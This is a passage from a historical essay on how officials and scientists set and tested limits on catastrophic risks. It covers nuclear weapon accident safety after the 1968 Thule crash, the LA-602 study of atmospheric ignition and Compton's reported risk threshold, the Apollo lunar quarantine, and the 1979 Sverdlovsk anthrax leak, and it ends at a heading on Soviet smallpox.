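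The government adopted much stricter limits after Thule. Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, set them out in a letter to the commission on 14 March 1968 (quoted in Wolfgang 2012, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*). In normal conditions, the probability that a component failure would set off a weapon could not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. In abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million per weapon for each accident. The 1957 study had allowed a 1-in-500,000 chance that a component failure would set off a large weapon ready for use, so the new limit for normal conditions was 2,000 times stricter.

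For 10,000 weapons with ten-year lives, Walske's limit for normal conditions is one in a million per year (10,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 ÷ 10). The National Security Archive says this figure also covers accidents, but under the letter's wording, the risk from accidents depends on how many there are. If 20 weapons a year went through crashes or fires, the letter's accident limit would allow a further 1-in-50,000 chance per year.

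Setting a limit did not ensure that existing weapons met it. Sandia's engineers found that they could not calculate the odds for those weapons, because too few had been in accidents and the possible accidents were too varied. *Nuclear weapon safety*, a summary of an expert panel's findings, reports that most weapons then in the stockpile would have to be modified or retired to meet modern safety criteria.

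### Safety against reliability

Military commanders want a weapon that always works when they order its use and never goes off otherwise. These aims conflict, because any device that blocks an accidental firing signal might also fail and block a real one. In 1959 General Thomas Power, the head of the Strategic Air Command, wrote of finding "a point of balance" between safety on the one hand and reliability and quick reaction on the other. A Sandia study that year described nuclear safety as "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages".

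When Sandia proposed switches that would stay open until a missile warhead was subjected to the forces of a real launch, the Army objected that another switch would make the weapon less reliable. The resistance was also partly a matter of pride. Sandia's engineers had nicknamed the devices "goofproofers", and Air Force officers told them that the service had no "goof off" personnel, according to *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history by a Sandia safety engineer, Stevens (2001).

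After 1968, Sandia's safety group began burning and crushing weapon parts to see what happened. Charred circuit boards conducted electricity where they should have blocked it, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. The engineers mounted the ruined parts on a board and showed them to visiting officials. Stevens recalled that some defence officials "reacted so angrily" that their comments "defied reason". In 1974 Sandia told the government that seven types of air-delivered weapon needed retirement or new safety equipment, and the response was "mostly delaying actions". Senior officials later decided they could carry on with more studies and improve the stockpile gradually, because no accidental nuclear explosion had yet occurred.

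The experiments led to a better design. Engineers enclosed the parts that trigger a detonation in a barrier, with a strong switch that would open it only for a signal unlikely to arise by chance. They also made some essential parts weak enough to fail early in a fire, so the bomb would be inoperable before the barrier gave way. Two independent safety devices that each fail once in a thousand accidents will both fail once in a million, so designers could claim to meet Walske's limit without testing millions of bombs. The claim depends on the devices being independent, because the calculation is wrong if a single event can disable both.

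Getting the improvements into service took outside pressure. In the late 1980s officials were still evading questions about a short-range missile carried by B-52s on ground alert. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the weapons laboratories testified to Congress and the *Washington Post* published the story. In 1990 Defence Secretary Richard Cheney banned crews from loading the missile on alert bombers in peacetime.

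Cheney gave up some readiness for safety, but the military had earlier refused to give up more. Between 1968 and 1970 Sandia worked on a "super-safe" bomb that would not detonate or spread plutonium even if it fell from a great height. The extra casing and padding would have made it three or four times as heavy as most hydrogen bombs, so each B-52 would have carried fewer bombs, and nobody built it.

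Like the generals, the Los Alamos Study Group opposed such spending. Its *Nuclear Weapons Safety* argues that weapon upgrades buy far less safety per dollar than other federal safety programmes. That may be true of the accidents that have happened, but it is harder to show for an accidental nuclear explosion, because nobody knows how likely one is.

### From a crash at Thule to a world war

The 1957 study warned that commanders might find it hard to tell an accidental explosion from an enemy attack, and that the United States might retaliate by mistake. Sandia's 1959 study also warned that an accident "might be mistaken for the opening round of an unannounced nuclear war". But the limits did not account for the risk of accidental war. The Army had matched explosions to earthquakes and floods, which carry no such risk, and the 1957 calculations assumed that only one weapon would go off.

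Thule was one of the worst places for such an accident. The base had a large radar that watched for Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic, and a sudden loss of contact with it could have meant either a technical fault or the start of an attack. To help tell the two apart, the Strategic Air Command kept a B-52 flying over the station around the clock, as the National Security Archive notes, citing Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993). If the radar went off the air, the crew could report whether it had been attacked.

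This precaution was itself dangerous, because the aircraft meant to rule out a false alarm carried four hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed at the station and one of them had exploded, headquarters would have lost contact with the radar and the crew at once. To headquarters, that would have looked much like a Soviet strike on the warning system. The bomber that crashed in 1968 was on this duty and came down within a few miles of the base.

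A war would have begun only if a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion or the aircraft had hit and destroyed the radar. Commanders would then have had to read the silence as an attack and retaliate before other evidence corrected them. Even at Walske's later limit, four bombs in one crash carried up to a 4-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, and the bombs at Thule predated that limit. The chance of war would have been lower still, by an amount that depended on how the people at headquarters reacted and how tense relations were that day. They did not retaliate after false missile alarms in other years.

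Nobody seems to have published a probability for this route to war. Wellerstein was sceptical about the equivalent danger at Goldsboro. When a reader asked whether people would have mistaken that explosion for a first strike, he replied that a single bomb falling on North Carolina, with no sign of an approaching bomber, would have been an odd one. Another reader answered that perceptions might matter more than facts in a panic, with minutes to decide. Wellerstein's objection is weaker for Thule, because an attacker might destroy a warning radar first.

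The United States ended airborne alert the day after the Thule crash. By then it also had missiles in submarines and underground silos that could survive a surprise attack, so it relied less on keeping armed bombers in the air than it had in 1961.

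## Whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The Army analysts who set limits for accidental nuclear explosions in 1955 could draw on half a century of earthquakes and floods. In 1942, the physicists planning the first atomic bomb had no precedent for the possible disaster they faced, a nuclear reaction that would spread through the air and kill everyone on Earth. Many people know the story from Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* (2023), in which the scientist in charge of building the bomb puts the chance of destroying the world at "near zero" and the test goes ahead. The real argument lasted much longer, and most of it took place after the test.

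### From Berkeley to Trinity

In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, met with about eight physicists at Berkeley. An atomic bomb works by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. The group also discussed using the bomb's heat to start fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they rarely fuse unless great heat makes them collide at high speed. Edward Teller, who wanted to build a fusion bomb, asked whether the heat might also fuse the nitrogen in the surrounding air. If each fusion released enough energy to cause more, the reaction might spread through the atmosphere.

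In 1991, Hans Bethe, who led the theorists at Los Alamos, discussed the possibility of igniting the atmosphere with the journalist John Horgan, who published a transcript in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) dates the visit to the summer of 1942. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* puts it in July 1943, but the earlier date fits Bethe's account better, since he remembered Oppenheimer leaving in the middle of the Berkeley discussions. The two men decided to carry on because they feared a German bomb, and to find out how large the danger was.

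Meanwhile, Bethe had checked Teller's idea, found unjustified assumptions in it, and concluded that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back. Bethe later said he would not have bothered to make the trip. At Los Alamos, Teller had the physicist Emil Konopinski work on the problem in more detail. They had to rely on theory because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

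People who had not seen the calculations continued to raise the question. AI Impacts quotes one scientist who complained that it "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where officials kept rediscovering it and asking again. In Germany, the armaments minister Albert Speer asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a chain reaction might continue indefinitely, and got no clear answer. Speer wrote that Hitler was not pleased to hear of this possibility. But according to Nautilus, the Germans neglected the bomb because they doubted they could build one in time.

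Shortly before the Trinity test in July 1945, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension. He worried instead that the initiator, which he had helped design, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, expected a quick flash, and when the light lasted several seconds he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire. He was reacting to a frightening sight, so this is weak evidence of what he had believed before the test.

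### The question comes back

People outside the project began asking about ignition within months of Hiroshima. Time reported that Bethe told a Senate committee ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Bethe (1946) called the public's concern "very well taken" and said scientists needed to examine it in great detail.

The US Navy was then preparing to explode atomic bombs at Bikini, one of them under water, in Operation Crossroads. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize for his work on high pressures, wrote to Bethe that the underwater bomb might start fusion in the sea. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought that to an outsider, any argument for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" would look very weak. He was less afraid of the catastrophe than of a public backlash against science if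 people learned that physicists had been casual about the risk. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. There is no clear sign that the letter changed anything, and the underwater test took place in July 1946.

Three weeks later, on 14 August, Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin completed LA-602, a secret report on whether nuclear bombs could ignite the atmosphere. It is the fullest early version of the argument available to historians. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier report in 1943, but we know it only from references, so we can't be sure how closely the reasoning before Trinity matched LA-602.

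### How LA-602 works

The report compares the rate at which fusion adds energy to a region of hot air with the rate at which radiation carries energy away. A reaction can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss in each new region it reaches.

In estimating the energy gain, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" follows a policy of "exaggerating the dangers" wherever the physics was uncertain. The most energetic reaction it treats as likely turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). This releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), roughly a tenth of the energy from splitting a plutonium nucleus. The paper assumes that every fusion releases this maximum and that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough to overcome their repulsion, although most such collisions would not cause fusion.

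The hot air loses energy mainly through its electrons. In air this hot, electrons have broken free of their atoms, and the fast nuclei pass energy to them. When an electron swerves past a nucleus, it gives off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they escape, and their energy can no longer drive fusion.

The authors called the loss divided by the gain the "safety factor". When it is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction stops. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures but shrinks as the air gets hotter, reaching about 1.6 at around 10 MeV, or roughly 100 billion degrees. Wiescher and Langanke write that a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

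A margin of 1.6 is small, but a bomb would also have to heat enough air. The alpha particles would travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so a heated sphere with a smaller radius would lose them to the cold air outside. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium, even if all the energy went into the air. The Trinity bomb fissioned about one kilogram. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" estimates that at most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy could heat the air this way, which left Trinity short by a factor of around a hundred million.

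In the bigger ball of hot air from a much larger bomb, escaping light would collide with electrons and take more energy from them. This is called the inverse Compton effect. The report's abstract says this extra energy loss would make a chain reaction in air impossible even with very large bombs, but Wiescher and Langanke quote an earlier part of the abstract as a sign that such bombs still posed a danger.

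LA-602 ends less confidently than its abstract. It concludes that the nitrogen reaction could not reasonably be expected to spread, and was even less likely to spread without limit. But it leaves open "the distant probability that some other less simple mode of burning" might keep itself going. It adds that a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres could still cause a worldwide disaster through shock and radioactive contamination. It calls further work "highly desirable" because of "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

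The philosopher David Hawkins used firmer language in the official history of Los Alamos, which he completed in 1947. He wrote that "science and common sense" had assured that the atmosphere could not be ignited.

### Measurement and proof

The further work came with the hydrogen bomb, which could release up to a thousand times as much energy as Trinity. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody told them directly why the government wanted the data, for security reasons. The team found that nitrogen fused less readily than LA-602 had assumed, so the true margin of safety was wider.

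Wiescher and Langanke write that fear of ignition persisted throughout the test programme, though there is little other evidence that it troubled the bomb designers much. The designers had learned how hard it is to start fusion even on purpose. The deuterium in a hydrogen bomb fuses far more easily than nitrogen, yet it took years to find a design in which an atomic bomb could ignite it. In 1942 the Berkeley group had expected this to happen without much trouble.

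The public argument resumed in November 1975, when the radiation physicist H. C. Dudley warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Within weeks, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, sent the government its response, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). Four years later two Livermore physicists, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, published a proof that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances.

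Weaver and Wood also found that, to burn, an ocean would need about twenty times as much deuterium as the Earth's oceans contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to ignite it. That is 400,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961.

### Three in a million

Dudley took his figure for the risk from Pearl Buck's account of her conversation with Compton, published in March 1959 in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday supplement. By her account, Compton had decided to stop the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth was more than about three in a million, and calculations then put it at "slightly less". He told her that accepting Nazi slavery would have been better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

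People often misquote Compton's number, which Buck reported as three in a million. Horgan gives it as one in three million and repeats this in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Buck's figure is about one in 333,000, so the misquotation makes Compton look nine times more cautious.

Bethe rejected the number. In his 1976 reply to Dudley, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". LA-602 supports him at least in part, because it contains no probability of ignition and no basis for calculating one. No record has come to light of any calculation Compton may have had in mind.

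It is harder to settle whether Compton named such a limit. Nautilus points out that Buck had no scientific training and that many of her quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Bethe said in 1976 that she had completely misunderstood Compton. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) argues that Compton would have corrected an error that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future, and he never did. He lived for another three years and was still lecturing in the month before he died. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe suggested through a colleague that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". This differs from Bethe's 1976 explanation because it implies that Compton did give the figure. Compton probably did, and it was probably a guess.

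With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths (2,300,000,000 × 3 ÷ 1,000,000 = 6,900). The Second World War killed that many people every few hours on average. Someone who counted only people then alive, and who thought the bomb might shorten the war by even a day, could have found the risk acceptable. That judgment changes if future generations count. AI Impacts calculates that the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 30 million lives, using a low estimate of ten trillion people still to be born.

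Compton's limit also bears on the critics' premise that tolerance of small harms does not show tolerance of large ones. The Army's peacetime limit on the chance of one of the very largest bombs exploding by accident was one in 100,000 per year. That is only about three times looser than Compton's limit for the end of the world, which would kill hundreds of times as many people. The comparison is rough, because Compton's limit was for a single wartime project and the Army's was an annual one for peacetime. Still, it suggests that people may not become more cautious in proportion to the stakes when the stakes are beyond their experience. Compton's figure has since become a reference point in debates about AI, where the physicist Max Tegmark has named a measure of risk the "Compton constant".

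### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Compton reportedly compared a calculated risk with a limit. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why this can mislead when the calculated risk is tiny. A calculation gives the chance of disaster only if the reasoning behind it is sound. The full chance has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(the argument is sound) + P(disaster if the argument is flawed) × P(the argument is flawed)

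Suppose that a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion. The report looks solid, so we allow only a one in a thousand chance that it contains a serious flaw. Disaster is unlikely even if it does, so we put the chance of disaster in that case at one in a thousand. The chance that the report is seriously flawed and disaster happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If disaster did happen, it would almost certainly be because the report was wrong.

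One chance in a thousand of a serious flaw is not a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every paper received the same scrutiny as those in leading journals. Safety cases for particle colliders have also had errors. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the safety case for Brookhaven's collider had not allowed for survivorship bias, five years after the collider began running. Their corrected bound on the risk was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

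But physicists still quote tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which Michelangelo Mangano, who had analysed the danger of black holes at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A figure that small cannot include the chance that the argument behind it is mistaken.

An unknown flaw in the calculation could make the true risk lower or higher, but a risk of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall. Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A bomb that heats the air to millions of degrees is different, because physicists could describe a way for it to cause a catastrophe.

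By this formula, Compton's limit for Trinity was close to the lowest risk that any single argument could support. Even if the physicists had concluded that ignition was strictly impossible, the same two guesses of one in a thousand would leave a risk of one in a million, a third of his limit. If the chance of a flaw was instead one in a hundred, the risk would be one in 100,000, more than three times the limit, and nobody in 1945 could have said which guess was better.

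Ord and colleagues say the best remedy is a second, independent argument that still holds if the first one fails. LA-602 partly meets this standard. The air could ignite only if the report was wrong about both the radiation losses and how much air a bomb could heat. The two arguments are not fully independent, because they rest on the same nuclear physics, but a shortfall by a factor of a hundred million leaves room for very large errors.

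Castle Bravo, one of the model failures that Ord and colleagues describe, came from the same laboratory less than eight years after LA-602. Bravo's designers underestimated how reactive lithium-7 was, whereas Konopinski, Marvin and Teller treated nitrogen as more reactive than it could be. This assumption protected them against the kind of mistake made at Bravo, but not against a way of burning they had failed to imagine.

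### How strict should the limit be?

Compton's limit looks much looser than those Kent proposed for particle colliders. Kent started from British rules for nuclear waste, which require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm until it is below one in a million per year. He assumed that a typical accident of this kind would kill about five people. Killing all six billion people then alive would be roughly a billion times worse, so he reasoned that the limit should be a billion times stricter, or one in a quadrillion per year.

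He then counted future people. If ten billion people at a time lived for a hundred years each until the Earth became uninhabitable in a billion years, 100 quadrillion lives would be at stake. That is ten million times the number alive at any one time, so it makes the limit ten million times stricter.

| Limit on the chance of killing everyone | Chance | Expected deaths among people then alive |
|---|---|---|
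| Compton's reported limit for the bomb project | 3 in a million, once | About 7,000 |
| The "asteroid test" | 1 in a billion per year | 6 per year |
| Kent, counting only people now alive | 1 in 10¹⁵ per year | 0.000006 per year |
| Kent, counting future generations | 1 in 10²² per year | 0.0000000000006 per year |

People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a rival standard, the asteroid test, which allows an artificial risk of extinction if it is smaller than the natural risk from a large asteroid. Kent found this unconvincing, because we do not normally let an industry kill people on the grounds that many more die of natural causes. He also answered the complaint that his limits would halt science by saying that nobody had yet tried hard to meet them. He thought that, in Brookhaven's case, more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have lowered the risk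 bounds a great deal.

The strongest objection to applying these limits to the Manhattan Project is that they leave out benefits. Kent accepts that a large enough benefit might justify a larger risk, though it would not make the risk negligible. A collider offers knowledge, while the bomb's builders thought they might be preventing a Nazi monopoly on nuclear weapons. But Germany surrendered before the Trinity test, which largely removed that benefit.

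### Accepted, ruled out or checked too little?

Alex Zhao's comparison between the Manhattan Project and AI treats ignition as an accepted risk, which conflates the fear of 1942 with the decision of 1945. Continuing the project in 1942 did not endanger the atmosphere, because only an explosion could ignite it and the scientists could still have stopped at any point before the first one. By 1945 the theorists who had studied the problem thought they had solved it. Compton is the only person on record as tolerating a definite chance of ignition. According to Bethe, he had never seen the calculations that reassured everyone else, and Los Alamos, not Compton's laboratory in Chicago, ran the test. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton was willing to run a small risk of extinction. That is some evidence for Zhao's view, but it shows only one man's attitude, as he described it fourteen years after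 the test.

Most of the evidence suggests that the physicists had ruled out atmospheric ignition, and later measurements confirmed that they were right. (The test did endanger people downwind through fallout.) Yet Bethe's certainty is clearest in statements he made decades later. Soon after the war he told senators only that ignition seemed extremely unlikely, although he may have been speaking with a scientist's usual caution.

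Teller's view at the time was more qualified. In October 1945 he wrote to Fermi that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the atmosphere. He thought the risks had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists' conclusions had then depended on "longer extrapolations from known facts". Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb, so he had a reason to make it look safe by comparison. But he had also raised the problem himself and overseen the work on it, and he was admitting that the evidence before Trinity had been weaker.

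In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to dismiss it. The scientists came close to meeting that burden on the physics, because their argument held even when they exaggerated the danger. Their checking was weaker, because Teller raised the problem, his colleagues solved it, and secrecy kept everyone else from examining the solution. Waiting for measurements like those at Oak Ridge would probably have delayed the bomb by years. An independent review would have taken far less time, and a sceptic such as Bridgman could have asked his questions before Trinity instead of eight months after it.

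## Organisms that might spread worldwide: the Apollo quarantine and Soviet smallpox

When NASA prepared to land astronauts on the Moon in the 1960s, outsiders feared that the crew would bring back microbes that could spread across the Earth. This was unlikely, but outsiders were able to examine the danger, as they had not been before the Trinity nuclear test, and some had legal powers to act on it. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was working on weapons made from smallpox, a disease that had already spread worldwide.

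### The fear of lunar germs

In 1962 the Space Science Board, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, warned that bringing destructive alien organisms to Earth could be "a disaster of enormous significance to mankind". The astronomer Carl Sagan thought harmful lunar life extremely unlikely, but he feared that any microbes that did reach Earth might multiply explosively. NASA paid the threat little attention until Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about it at a budget hearing in 1963, according to *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (Carter, 2001), a history based on the agency's records.

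In July 1964 scientists and federal officials held a conference on back contamination, the risk of bringing organisms from space to Earth. They concluded that nobody could rule out life on the Moon. Lunar organisms might kill life on Earth, or might outgrow it as crab grass takes over a lawn. In an Effective Altruism Forum essay about how the government came to take the problem seriously, Ray found no sign that anyone at the time was worried about human extinction specifically. People compared the danger to smallpox reaching the Americas, but they did not set an upper limit on the harm.

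The Public Health Service could cause NASA the most trouble because it had legal authority to keep communicable diseases out of the country. In 1965 one of its officials, James Goddard, warned that the service would refuse to admit the returning astronauts unless NASA changed its plans. Early the next year the government set up the Interagency Committee on Back Contamination, which included NASA, the National Academy and the departments responsible for health, farming and wildlife. The regulators insisted on more than an advisory role. After eighteen months of argument, they agreed to take no action affecting the lunar programme unless every agency on the committee supported it, which gave NASA a veto. NASA promised to consult the committee before doing anything that might compromise containment, unless the safety of the mission required otherwise.

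Congress approved $8.1 million to build a Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston. Staff there would isolate the astronauts until 21 days after their first exposure to lunar material, and would test samples on plants and animals. In March 1966 George Mueller, NASA's head of manned space flight, told a congressional hearing that the chance of bringing back anything deadly was "one in a hundred million". At a later hearing he said "one in a billion". Carter reports no calculation behind either figure and no new evidence to explain the tenfold change. Even the higher figure is one 300th of Compton's reported limit on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Mueller was asking for money at the time, and argued that biologists considered odds like these a real risk.

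### Three astronauts and everyone else

The laboratory could protect the Earth only if lunar material reached it without escaping on the way. Apollo capsules came down in the sea, and NASA originally planned to lift the capsule onto a ship unopened. In October 1966 it found that no American aircraft carrier had a deck crane rated to do this in high seas with the crew inside, according to National Academies Press' *A History of the Lunar Receiving Laboratory*. The astronauts would have to open the hatch while they floated in the Pacific. The capsule would also release cabin air into the atmosphere at about 10,000 feet. Engineers considered a filter for this air and rejected it because it would weigh 30 pounds. (The crew brought home more than that in rock and soil, though a filter would have had to make the outward journey too.)

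NASA's engineers argued that the cabin would be clean by the time the hatch opened. The canisters that removed carbon dioxide would also trap microbes during the 63-hour flight home, and the astronauts would vacuum up the dust. Before climbing out, they would put on isolation suits with filtered masks. The committee still wanted a filter on the ventilation system that ran after splashdown. Deke Slayton, who was in charge of the flight crews, replied that the filter would raise carbon dioxide to dangerous levels and make the cabin unbearably hot within about twelve minutes. He also refused to let a crane hoist the capsule with his astronauts inside. He had good reason to worry about recoveries at sea, because the astronaut Gus Grissom had nearly drowned in 1961 when his capsule sank.

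NASA put this priority into a written guideline: "The preservation of human life should take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine." This referred to the lives of astronauts and laboratory staff, but an organism dangerous enough to justify a quarantine would threaten everyone else too. If an astronaut fell too ill for the laboratory to treat, NASA planned to move him out of quarantine, even though he would have been the person most likely to be carrying a lunar disease.

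Wolf Vishniac, who represented the National Academy on the committee, said that opening the capsule at sea made the rest of the quarantine pointless. He complained that NASA was using the programme's "irresistible progress" to dismiss inconvenient restraints. In April 1969 the committee's chairman, David Sencer, head of the federal disease-control centre in Atlanta, wrote to NASA that the recovery plan "violates the concept of containment". Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, an online copy of NASA's official history, records that the committee considered recommending a delay to the first landing but decided against it. It asked for a filter on later missions, and on the first only if fitting one would not delay the launch. Sencer called the "theoretical risk" acceptable as long as the crew followed strict cleaning procedures.

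About 3.6 billion people were alive in 1969. At Mueller's odds, a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of killing them all amounts to 36 expected deaths, and a one-in-a-billion chance to 3.6. Both figures exceed the crew of three, so counting only expected deaths, a recovery method that reliably contained the organisms would have been a reasonable trade even if it were certain to kill the astronauts.

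That conclusion rests on the doubtful assumptions that a deadly organism would kill everyone and that a sealed capsule would have prevented an outbreak. Most "deadly" organisms would kill only some of the people exposed to them. If an outbreak killed one person in a thousand, the higher odds would give 0.036 expected deaths, about as many as a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing the three-man crew. Sealing the capsule would also have saved nobody if the microbes had later escaped from the laboratory. Still, nothing in these histories suggests that NASA or the committee compared expected deaths. They weighed the danger to three men they knew against a danger from microbes that most of them did not believe in.

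### A laboratory that leaked

An inspection of the laboratory in late 1968 found 140 deficiencies. During a month-long rehearsal the following March, containment failed at least once in every part of the building. John Hodge, who had led the inspection, suggested testing the laboratory with a live germ that makes people ill for several days but rarely kills them. NASA's managers and the committee objected because a leak might have sickened much of Houston or thousands of NASA employees just before the landing. They were probably right about the local danger, but if they did not trust the laboratory to contain a known and fairly mild germ, they had little reason to trust it with an unknown one.

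According to National Academies Press, many participants thought a technical rehearsal in June went no better, but the laboratory's temporary director declared it a success. Nobody inspected the building again to confirm that NASA had made the changes its reviewers wanted. The final signature on the last certificate of readiness came less than 24 hours before the astronauts splashed down.

On 24 July 1969 the capsule vented its air and landed in the Pacific, and a Navy diver passed isolation suits through the hatch. Swimmers sprayed disinfectant around the opening and on the astronauts. When the crew took off their suits aboard the carrier, they found salt water inside, which suggests the suits had leaked. In Houston a glove ruptured and an autoclave (a steam sterilizer) leaked. Six technicians went into quarantine after these breaches, according to Apollo Explorer. The historian Dagomar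 Degroot counts 24 workers exposed to lunar material in all. Neither the technicians nor the astronauts became ill, and the astronauts left quarantine on the evening of 10 August.

That December, a cut glove caused another breach, exposing eleven people to the next crew's samples. Some others who had been exposed hurried out before guards arrived to enforce the quarantine. NASA stopped quarantining crews after Apollo 14, by which time tests had found no lunar life.

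### What NASA knew and what it said

Degroot's *One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes?* (2023) argues that these failures would not have surprised the people in charge. CTV News' *We're lucky that the moon had no dangerous microorganisms* (2023) quotes his finding that federal officials "privately agreed" that the missions would release any lunar microbes into the biosphere. The scientists at the 1964 conference thought a quarantine was necessary but doubted that it could contain an organism. They expected it, at best, to delay an escape until researchers found a countermeasure.

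Degroot writes that the Apollo quarantine protocol "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The chance of a disaster was the chance that the astronauts would bring back a dangerous organism, multiplied by the chance that it would then escape. If escape was nearly certain, the quarantine barely reduced the risk, and the Earth was safe almost entirely because the Moon was lifeless.

NASA sounded more confident in public. In 1966 its deputy administrator, Robert Seamans, assured Congress that the agency would take all possible precautions because "we, of course, must not take any risks". NASA repeated in a press release before the flight that it was taking every precaution. It correctly told people that contamination was very unlikely, but it did not tell them that its precautions would probably fail if they were ever needed. According to Degroot, it also largely hid the laboratory's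 breaches.

Degroot mainly blames the space race, writing that NASA's managers feared any delay would let Soviet cosmonauts land first. According to the Deccan Herald, an official wrote in a 1965 memo that NASA was morally obligated to prevent contamination even if this changed the mission's weight, cost or schedule. Four years later NASA had spent heavily on the problem but would not accept added weight or delay. Yet President Kennedy's deadline for a landing, the end of 1969, was still more than five months away at launch. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket had exploded on its pad two weeks earlier, but the managers had settled the recovery plan in the spring and could not have counted on that.

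NASA's defenders can say that it did far more than the evidence required, since most scientists expected the Moon to be sterile. Christopher Kraft, who directed flight operations, thought "a few scientists crying wolf" had forced the agency to spend millions on a quarantine that was "stupid" but "politically mandatory". Ray considers the same spending a success because an abstract argument about an unproven danger moved Congress and several federal agencies to act. Perfect containment may also have been impossible. In a study described by McGill University, Frederick Moxley and Anthony Ricciardi argue that no existing facility on Earth can guarantee to contain an unknown alien microbe brought back by a future mission, and they propose building one on the Moon.

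These points make NASA's decision to fly look reasonable, but they don't justify its assurances or settle whether it should have waited a few months. A better rehearsed laboratory would have cost little compared with the rest of the Apollo programme, and robotic probes might have returned samples for testing before any astronaut landed. The Soviet Union tried to return samples by probe in July 1969, but Luna 15 crashed on the Moon while Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin were there. Luna 16 succeeded the following year.

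### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The danger from the Soviet biological weapons programme was less hypothetical. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military compound in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief at the time of the accident, admitted that the military had caused the deaths.

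The American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that visited the city and worked out where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound, in line with the wind on 2 April. Farm animals died along the same line up to about 50 kilometres away. The disease spread no further because people with anthrax very rarely infect others. Many more people might have died if the wind had blown towards the city centre, but even that would have been a regional disaster at most.

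At Sverdlovsk, as with Castle Bravo, a military project harmed people downwind and the authorities then gave a false or misleading explanation. The accident also shows that the Soviet Union was violating the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which it had ratified. But it is weak evidence about willingness to risk a global catastrophe. The same programme's work on smallpox is a better test.

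### Smallpox and the outbreak at Aralsk

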